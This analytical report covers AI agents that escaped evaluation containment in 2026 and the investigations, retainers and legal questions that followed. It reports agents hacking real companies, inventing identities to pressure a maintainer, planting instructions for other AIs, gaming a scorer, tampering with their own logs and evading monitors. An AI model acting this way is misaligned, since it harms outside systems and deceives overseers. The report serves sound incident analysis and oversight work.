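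The institute was comparing two practice networks, using seven models and 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. In the same effort, the agent also messaged real people and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert.

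The 10 affected runs were about 8% of the total, a far higher rate of unsanctioned actions than at Irregular. Nine of them were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 runs with the other five models produced no unsanctioned actions. The runs weren't fully independent, however, because one breach of containment made others easier. One agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and reused, and OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

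The prompt was better than the ones used at Irregular. It identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't specify how the agents could and couldn't use the internet. A list of permitted targets evidently doesn't restrict an agent enough if the agent can use other people's accounts and services to reach those targets.

In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Similarly, at Irregular, the models in three of Anthropic's four incidents had been unable to reach their intended targets. Broken tasks seem to be a common trigger, probably because a model that can't succeed as intended keeps looking for another way. They don't explain every case, since some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

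AISI's monitoring worked better than Irregular's. A general security alert flagged data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the institute says monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

AISI also admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Willison (2026), a software developer who has kept a running log of these incidents, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI had less excuse than a firm that thought its environment was sealed, although Willison's criticism is easier to make in hindsight.

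### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Similar problems continued after the summer's disclosures. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reports three events in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data.

The agents were taking part in an outside alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how well it can hack. The events suggest that controls designed only for hacking tests would be insufficient. The rules Anthropic introduced for its partners in August apply in full to cyber-related evaluations, and the company says it plans to extend them to other work.

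### Supplier error, developer error or misalignment

Meta attributes the fault to its supplier, Irregular. There is good evidence for this, since Irregular built the environment, chose the clashing name and acknowledges human error. Irregular also says the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour.

Others have questioned the developers' role. In a letter of 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta about its safeguards, its ability to detect anomalies and its process for authorising tests with reduced protections. A developer chooses the contractor, removes the safeguards and can ask for proof that the environment is sealed. Anthropic accepted that much of this criticism applied to it. It had spent the spring strengthening its security, but says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had relied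 largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

The third explanation is misalignment, meaning the model itself behaved in a way its developer didn't intend. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure. The models had read that they were in a simulation, so it seemed reasonable for them to treat what they found as simulated. Tim Hua disputed this on the forum LessWrong the same day, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes Claude's behaviour as unauthorised resource acquisition, and compares it to the Hugging Face case because a model continued after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

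Anthropic's position has since moved closer to that of its critics. On 31 August it described the incidents as a failure of operational security combined with two alignment problems. On 9 September it assessed those problems more fully. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, or persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it shouldn't have relied only on what Claude had written to make such strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

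The change is based partly on resampling experiments. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and observed whether it acted differently. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

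Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer limits might well have helped. The internal research model had stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which made it look like the best behaved of the three, but it carried on in most of the repeated runs.

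This last result is relevant to Google's claims that Gemini's conduct wasn't misalignment and that the model stopped by itself. Three runs that ended well are weak evidence that it would reliably stop. Adkins said the incidents showed the importance of training powerful models "to behave responsibly", according to i24NEWS's *Google says Gemini accessed external companies’ systems during cybersecurity test* (2026). Her remark implies that the model's behaviour played some part in the outcome.

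Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

The three explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is persuasive because a model can't attack a company it can't reach. The set-up errors made the incidents possible, and the models' behaviour determined how much harm followed. Irregular made the errors, but developers had the authority and the means to check its work. At AISI, the fault lay in a deliberate choice of set-up and in how the agents used it, rather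 than in a mistaken connection.

### Realism and isolation

Testers have good reason to want a model to have internet access. Real attackers look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords. A model tested without these resources may fail at a task that it could complete for a criminal who has them.

However, this argument doesn't justify what happened at Irregular, where those tests were supposed to run without the internet. It does apply to AISI, but the institute said it needed tools, and a firm could provide much of what it needed by storing copies of them inside the environment or allowing connections only to a short list of sites. Even a limited connection needs testing, as the escape in the Hugging Face case showed.

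Realism also makes mistakes more dangerous, because a practice company with a plausible name is more likely to share it with a real one. Using a reserved domain ending that nobody can register, such as ".test", would rule out a clash, but a capable model would then easily recognise that it was in an exercise and might behave differently.

Anthropic now isolates test environments by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. This is sensible because an open connection always puts outsiders at risk, and the benefit of realism varies by test. Isolation will probably make some evaluations less informative, so developers can treat a model's failure in a sealed environment as only weak evidence that it would fail outside.

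### The controls each party has promised

| Organisation | Controls announced since the incidents |
|---|---|
| Irregular | Agree each test's set-up and assumptions with the client; recheck invented names before each run; add layers of detection; expand manual review; create an internal team to challenge its security assumptions |
| Anthropic, for itself and its partners | No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation; supervised escape attempts; tasks that can be solved; explicit scope; live monitoring that ends a run |
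| AISI | Finer network controls; a case-by-case justification for internet access; live monitoring that can block actions; checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable |
| OpenAI | A review of its outside testing, covering scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting |
| Google | Adjusted testing procedures, agreed with its testing partner |

Anthropic's list is the most specific. Before an evaluation begins, the partner should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. Prompts should also state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if a misconfigured network makes the claim false.

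Checking the connection before each run would have been the most effective way to prevent the incidents at Irregular. It would not have helped at AISI, where the connection was intentional, so the institute needs tighter network limits and live monitoring. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors that also check network activity are harder to mislead in this way.

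Irregular has also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, including common standards for internet access, and OpenAI has said it will take part. No published version had been found by early December 2026, four months after Irregular first said it was working on one. Until such standards exist, a firm that tests models for several developers may have to follow different containment rules for each.

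## Incident-response retainers and what an AI developer would need from one

Containment can fail despite such rules, and a developer then needs investigators quickly. Companies often prepare for ordinary hacking by signing an incident-response retainer, a contract that secures a firm's help before a breach occurs. CyberScoop calls the practice common among Fortune 500 companies. A retainer saves the client from negotiating terms during a crisis. It also reserves some of the firm's time, which CrowdStrike advertises as protection when one large incident hits many organisations at once.

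### How a retainer works

The client usually buys hours in advance. CrowdStrike's *Professional Services Catalog* (2024) lists four tiers, and clients who buy more hours get a faster response.

| Tier | Minimum prepaid hours | First remote response | Staff on their way to the site | Value of the hours at $450 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 8 hours | 2 days | $49,500 |
| 2 | 160 | 6 hours | 2 days | $72,000 |
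| 3 | 248 | 4 hours | 1 day | $111,600 |
| 4 | 480 | 2 hours | 1 day | $216,000 |

The last column uses the hourly rate in CrowdStrike's *Statement of Work* (2021) for the State of Illinois, so it gives only a rough idea of what a retainer costs. The Illinois contract estimated 240 hours for initial triage, the work of finding out how serious an incident is and how far it has spread. A client on either of the two lower tiers would run out of hours before finishing a triage that long. CrowdStrike then continues at its current hourly rate if the client asks it to.

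The guarantee covers how soon the firm responds, not how soon it solves the problem, and it depends on staff being available. It takes effect seven days after purchase, so a company that buys a retainer after discovering a breach can't immediately demand a two-hour response. Each request uses at least 40 hours unless the two sides agree otherwise, and time spent writing reports counts.

Unused hours expire after a year. Clients can spend them on preparation instead, such as practice exercises or penetration tests, but must approve that work within the first ten months. Trustwave (2024), another security company, sells a basic retainer of 40 hours a year and lets clients use leftover hours for three more months.

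Some retainers don't involve prepaid hours. Arctic Wolf's *Incident Response Retainer* describes a plan that covers one incident per subscription period, with a response within three hours, and charges by the hour after that. CrowdStrike's *Flex for Services* sells a guaranteed response in two or eight hours. That response is only a conversation about what has happened, after which the client decides whether to pay for an investigation. CrowdStrike may start work once the client approves an estimate by email, but it can stop if the two sides haven't signed a separate contract within three days.

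Cybereason also requires clients to name a point of contact, complete a questionnaire beforehand and obtain any consents the work needs. It promises a response within four business hours, so a client that calls on a Friday evening may have to wait until Monday.

The terms also cover the evidence that CrowdStrike's forensic tools collect, such as records of running processes, user accounts, file fingerprints and network data. The firm encrypts this data and stores it in the United States or the European Union, though staff in several other countries can view it. If a lawsuit or government investigation of the client requires CrowdStrike to testify or hand over documents, the client pays for CrowdStrike's time and legal fees.

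### Lawyers and insurers

A client might not be free to choose its investigators. Many companies have cyber insurance, which pays for an investigation after a breach. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) interviewed 69 people about how this works and collected 24 insurers' lists of approved firms. They found that insurers ask clients to call a hotline, typically run by a law firm. The lawyer then recommends investigators from the insurer's list, who have typically accepted fees about 30% below the market rate.

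A company can use a firm that isn't on the insurer's list, but it must add that firm when it buys the policy and may have to pay the difference in price. A retainer the insurer doesn't know about could therefore leave the company with part of the bill.

A client's lawyers often hire the investigators, mainly to keep the findings confidential. Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift* reported that nearly half of companies call in lawyers to lead the investigation. CrowdStrike requires a separate letter for confidential work, signed by the firm, the client and the client's lawyers. CrowdStrike's response times can depend on that letter, so a company that wants speed and confidentiality should agree on the wording in advance.

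### The first days of an ordinary breach

Suppose a company on CrowdStrike's third tier finds an unfamiliar administrator account at 9 a.m. on a Monday. It calls the CrowdStrike and insurance hotlines and preferably avoids its own email, which the intruder may be reading. CrowdStrike should respond by 1 p.m. The lawyers sign the engagement letter, and the responders estimate how many hours they will need.

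The responders then install their tools and copy evidence, ideally before anyone wipes an affected machine. They work out which systems the intruder reached and help the client cut off access. If they need to be on site, they should be travelling by Tuesday. The lawyer typically joins a daily call and advises on whom the client must notify, since some laws set deadlines for notification. Five responders working ten-hour days would use up the 248 hours by the end of Friday.

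### The first days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident began with warnings that OpenAI didn't treat as an emergency. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation the models were taking. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

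OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still didn't know that its own models were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

| Date | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Receives an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 UTC; begins stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
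| 20 July | Removes 22 administrator accounts that the models had created; blocks the evaluation; finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Discloses the incident publicly |
| 23 July | Has shut down work with the main model's family and locked its weights |
| 25 July | Stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shuts down another version from the same family that it had missed; names CrowdStrike as an adviser |

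More than five hours passed after the alert before the first runs stopped, and by then agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The response went faster the next day because OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used for storage.

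OpenAI has worked with CrowdStrike since the early days of the response. It asked the firm to check its understanding of what the models did in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how they affected other third parties. CrowdStrike also helped identify changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures. The technical report lists it among experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning it worked for OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI hasn't publicly described a standing retainer with CrowdStrike, so it is unclear whether the two had a contract before July.

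A retainer would probably have made little difference to the timing. Even the fastest tier only shortens the wait after the client calls, and OpenAI discovered its role a week after the intrusion ended. Clear rules about when to call would have been more useful, because on 5 July the responders already had evidence of a serious compromise.

OpenAI is writing rules for its staff on which model behaviours require escalation and who can pause the work. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A retainer could set the same triggers for calling in an outside firm, such as an agent trying to leave its test environment.

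### What an ordinary retainer leaves out

Conventional forensics reconstructs what happened on computers and networks. When a model caused the incident, investigators also need its transcripts, its prompts and settings, and the exact version that ran. None of the retainers described above specifically covers these. OpenAI kept the main model in restricted storage, but one related version was not found until ten days after the first alert. A developer could avoid such a delay by keeping a register of every version in use and giving the retained firm access to it.

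Investigators also have to protect the transcripts from the models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour and found that agents had tried to tamper with logs of their own actions, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An AI retainer should therefore require a copy of every transcript to be kept where the models can't reach it.

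Rerunning the model is another task that a general security firm has little reason to plan for. Anthropic's resampling experiments on its own incidents, for example, needed a working copy of each model. A developer that has quarantined a dangerous model will be reluctant to switch it on again, so the contract should specify who can approve a rerun, which computers can be used, and who pays for the computing time.

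The investigators must also explain why the model acted as it did, because the reason can change the remedy. In July, OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. METR and Redwood later found that the models had already worked out how to produce the answers, and had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could get it to accept their answers as properly solved.

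OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that many agents continued for this reason, although OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were worried about. It found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An investigator who saw only the stolen files might have recommended protecting the answers better, but the agents' reasoning suggests that the causes were impossible tasks and a misunderstood scorer.

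When a testing firm runs the evaluation, it and the developer each hold part of the evidence. Irregular wants companies to share forensic evidence such as transcripts under "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time", but it hasn't yet said what the framework should contain. One is needed because a transcript can reveal an unreleased model's abilities, the firm's test tasks and a victim's data.

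A firm with several developers as clients also has to decide what it can tell one client about a fault found through another. OpenAI learned of its case at Irregular five days after Anthropic identified its own. A framework could require the firm to warn, within a day, every client that used the same environment, without sharing anyone's transcripts.

### How a retainer can weaken confidentiality

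In the United States, people who sue a company can demand relevant documents from it, including a forensic report on a breach. The company can resist mainly by claiming attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with consultants the lawyers rely on. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect litigation. An existing retainer can undermine a claim to work-product protection, as it did for the bank Capital One.

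Capital One had a contract with Mandiant, a large incident-response firm, from 2015 and renewed its terms in January 2019. In July 2019 the bank confirmed a breach that affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, and it hired a law firm the next day. The bank, the law firm and Mandiant then signed a letter that put the lawyers in charge of the investigation. Mandiant sent its report to the law firm in September. Customers who sued the bank asked for a copy of the report.

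A magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, and on 25 June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in *In re Capital One*. To withhold the report, the bank had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and nobody disputed that it was. The bank also had to show that Mandiant wouldn't have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation, and it failed to.

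The new letter covered the same services as the existing contract. The bank had paid for the retainer as a "business critical" expense, and Mandiant drew on that money first. The report also went to the board, the regulators, the auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department, which suggested that the bank wanted it for business reasons.

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) quotes the bank's objection that such a ruling would push companies to give up retainers or hire investigators who don't know their systems. The court replied that companies could use different vendors, different scopes of work or separate teams. The law firm thinks a different scope of work may be the most practical option. It advises companies to have their lawyers sign a new, specific contract after a breach, to consider whether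 they need a report at all, and to limit who sees it.

Some courts would reach a different result. Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege* cites decisions that protected this kind of material when preparing for litigation was a key reason for the work, even if it wasn't the only one. A developer that hires investigators through its lawyers, as OpenAI did, therefore has some chance of keeping their findings confidential. The chance is better if the developer had no existing contract for the same work.

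### What lawyers keep out of writing

*Lessons Lost* examines how these legal concerns affect investigations. Woods and colleagues interviewed 20 incident responders, 16 insurance professionals, 28 lawyers and five others. In the first stage, they drafted 12 general statements about the market, invited practitioners to challenge them at an online workshop, and rejected one as a result. The second stage focused on lawyers' advice.

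Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommendations in writing. They worried that if a client ignored a written recommendation and suffered another breach, a plaintiff could use the recommendation as proof of negligence. One lawyer estimated that 75% of their cases had a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now had none. A responder said that fewer than 5% of cases ended with a request for a formal report, and one of the largest US cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. When investigators write a report, lawyers may change it. One responder described a long argument over whether a report could state that "the server was vulnerable".

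These percentages are individual estimates and may not hold for the whole market. The researchers also didn't record how many people declined to take part. However, lawyers, responders and a regulator all described a decline in written reports, and the lawyers had little reason to invent it.

The effect on security is less certain. Most lawyers thought clients were as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, while responders said a written report helps a security team argue for funding and track its progress. The study didn't measure which group was right. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to keep findings confidential. The problem is largely American. Woods told The Stack, a technology news site, that the most extreme practices are much less common in the UK, where lawsuits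 over breaches matter less.

### Whether AI retainers would hide lessons too

An AI developer has similar reasons to avoid a written record. If its model breaks into another company's systems, that company may sue, and a finding that the developer ignored an early alert would help the plaintiff's case.

The developers have nevertheless published a good deal so far. In its 38-page technical report, OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Forlini points out that the report omits the prompt given to the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's account. OpenAI also had little choice about disclosing the incident, since Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. Anthropic is a better example of openness, because it disclosed incidents that the affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed. But nobody outside the companies can know how many incidents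 they have kept private.

Lawyers would find it harder to keep the basic facts of an AI incident out of writing. Developers record transcripts during tests whether or not they expect a lawsuit, so under the reasoning in the Capital One case, the transcripts probably wouldn't count as work product. Lawyers could more easily stop anyone from writing an analysis of why the model acted as it did and what should change. Other developers and testing firms would learn the most from that analysis, since few of them could make sense of thousands of raw transcripts.

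One argument for confidentiality is that companies call for help sooner if they don't fear that the findings will be used against them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives this some support. It examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and finds that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two often require opposite designs. For example, a voluntary system intended for learning won't work if companies expect a fine for reporting.

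That is only indirect evidence about retainers, because a private investigator can't fine its client. Some lawyers in *Lessons Lost* worried that weak confidentiality would deter companies from commissioning security assessments before a breach, but most thought the need for security usually outweighed this fear. It's also unclear whether confidentiality would have made OpenAI respond sooner. OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

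A developer could also separate the confidential work for its lawyers from the work of learning lessons. The Capital One ruling mentions a 2015 case in which the retailer Target ran two investigations, one for its lawyers and another into how its breach happened. After inspecting documents privately, the court in that case protected the lawyers' investigation. OpenAI's arrangement was similar in some ways, since CrowdStrike assisted its lawyers while METR and Redwood published their own report. A retainer could provide for both from the start, although two investigations would cost more and people suing the developer could still use the unprotected one.

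Woods and colleagues suggest changing the law instead. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using security investigations in court and, in return, require companies to record and share specified evidence. The researchers acknowledge that this protection would make it harder for people harmed by a company's carelessness to win damages. In an AI incident, those people could include the owners of systems that a model attacked without their consent.

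## Who controls an outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the Hugging Face incident, while CrowdStrike did not. Publication doesn't guarantee that their report was independent, which depends on the terms OpenAI had agreed with the two non-profits.

### What independence means

An assessor's independence depends on who sets the scope, who chooses the evidence the assessor sees, who can edit or block the report, and who can compel answers. A developer that controls any of these can influence the findings without asking anyone to write something false. It can limit the inquiry to days when its staff did well, hand over only some of the transcripts, delete an embarrassing paragraph, or decline to answer questions.

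An assessor can have one of these freedoms without the others. For example, a developer might let it publish whatever it likes but show it very little. Asking about each kind of control separately is therefore more informative than calling an assessor independent or not.

Competence is separate from independence and legal authority. OpenAI's researchers probably understood the models better than anyone else, but they worked for OpenAI. A judge could order the company to hand over every transcript but would need help understanding them.

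A neutral investigator has no stake in the result. Someone suing OpenAI could obtain documents through a court and draw conclusions from them without anyone's permission, but would want them to show negligence. METR has less of a stake because it takes no payment for these inquiries, but it sees only what the developer agrees to show it.

Companies often use "independence" to mean something closer to neutrality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet those conditions and still sign a contract that lets the developer veto its report, as METR had done for a review of Anthropic that it published five days after the announcement.

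### The inquiry at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried out the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms in unusual detail. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, making six days in all. They published the report on 26 August.

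#### Scope

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI requested the question about ExploitGym. A developer has an interest in asking whether a test was flawed, because the answer may shift some blame away from its model. But the question was also a good one, because ExploitGym contained impossible tasks.

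OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its reasons were that a model first gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but they had no mandate to check whether the access on 26 June was the first.

The inquiry's dates excluded much of what happened. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's whole response to the attack also came after that date.

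The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore couldn't assess how OpenAI had handled the warnings of 27 June and 5 July, even though both fell within the agreed dates. Outsiders know about those warnings mainly from OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

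This gap has since narrowed somewhat. METR's *Updates* page lists a project, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The project tested the monitoring system but did not examine the decisions OpenAI's staff made in July.

#### Evidence

OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which the investigators pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts and said it had not redacted them, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

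On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection method tends to over-represent the agents most active in the attack. After the investigators pointed this out in a draft, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main board during the incident.

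The later visits changed what the investigators thought had happened. For example, they had thought a recurring word on the board referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have published that mistake or said much less.

They also tested how complete the new set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript each one came from. They estimated that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many had small gaps.

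A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If 97 of the messages had matched, the true share could plausibly have been from about 92% to 99%. The test also compares one set of OpenAI's data with another, so it could detect missing transcripts but not messages missing from the board's records. Still, it is a much better safeguard than taking the developer's word, and other investigators could copy it.

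The most serious gap was that the investigators couldn't query the main model, an unreleased research model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't query it either. The investigators therefore couldn't run resampling experiments like Anthropic's.

There was too much evidence for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also supplied. The same model was behind the other 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

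The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for this work. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use the model, from 40 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. OpenAI was generous with both, but a less cooperative developer could greatly slow an inquiry by limiting either one, even if it handed over every document.

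#### Editing

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the report could broadly describe the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The two sides negotiated wording to describe what was missing.

The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted there.

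A statement like this limits the damage from redactions, because readers at least learn when something important is missing. It can't reveal pressure that changes a report without a redaction. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

METR relies on good relationships with companies, and Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. In a footnote, they admit that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but say that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

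The report shows no obvious sign of a softened finding. It describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents joining an attack that they recognised was outside their task, which reflects badly on the company. But a reader can't tell which judgement calls the concern affected, or what the report would have emphasised without it. Refusing payment didn't remove the problem, because METR also needs access that only the developer can grant.

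### What METR had asked for

METR proposed a much deeper kind of inquiry on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to keep systematic records of cases in which agents seriously misbehave, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

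Investigators would establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for the root cause, asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly, and would assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with that cause.

To answer these questions, METR thinks investigators need to:

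- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts or the environments in which the models worked;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

METR would add ablation tests to the most thorough investigations, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

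The OpenAI inquiry was relatively narrow. Six of its seven questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed, but it did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have been willing to cause more severe harm, or how training had produced the behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that METR had said explicitly that its review would not be a comprehensive root-cause investigation.

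These omissions matter because an investigator with only transcripts and interviews can describe what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons, but can't test whether those were the real reasons. Such tests helped change Anthropic's account of its own incidents.

Developers have the most reason to keep outsiders away from the questions that would do most to prevent another incident. Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and retraining a large model without part of its data is expensive. Sharing the data with an outside assessor could also expose it to theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive, but an assessor that held a developer's training data would be a much more attractive target.

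Most of these tests could take place on the developer's own computers, with the investigators choosing what to run. That would reduce the risk of theft, though the developer would still have to trust the investigators with what they learned.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced in September 2026, is broader than the one with OpenAI. It covers all four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems, and it runs for eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR can look for a wider pattern in transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic is allowing its employees to share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

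METR should also have an easier job there because it has more time and far less evidence to examine. The four incidents involved seven runs, each by a single agent, whereas about 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI.

No report on the Anthropic incidents had turned up by early December 2026, about a month after the first eight weeks would have ended. METR's *Updates* page did not list one as of 23 November, but this is weak evidence that none had been published, because the page didn't list the August report on OpenAI either. The investigation may also have been extended. Until METR publishes, outsiders cannot check whether it received the access Anthropic promised.

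#### A review that Anthropic could veto

METR has also worked at Anthropic on very different terms. In August 2026 Anthropic produced a risk report setting out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block it.

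Anthropic made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved its methodology after the company commented, but did not change its conclusions. It tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but it found Anthropic's report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

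METR was therefore able to publish serious criticism under a contract that let Anthropic suppress it. That reflects well on both organisations, but the veto could still do harm. The public doesn't learn of a review that a developer blocks, so the published reviews can't show how often a veto changes the outcome.

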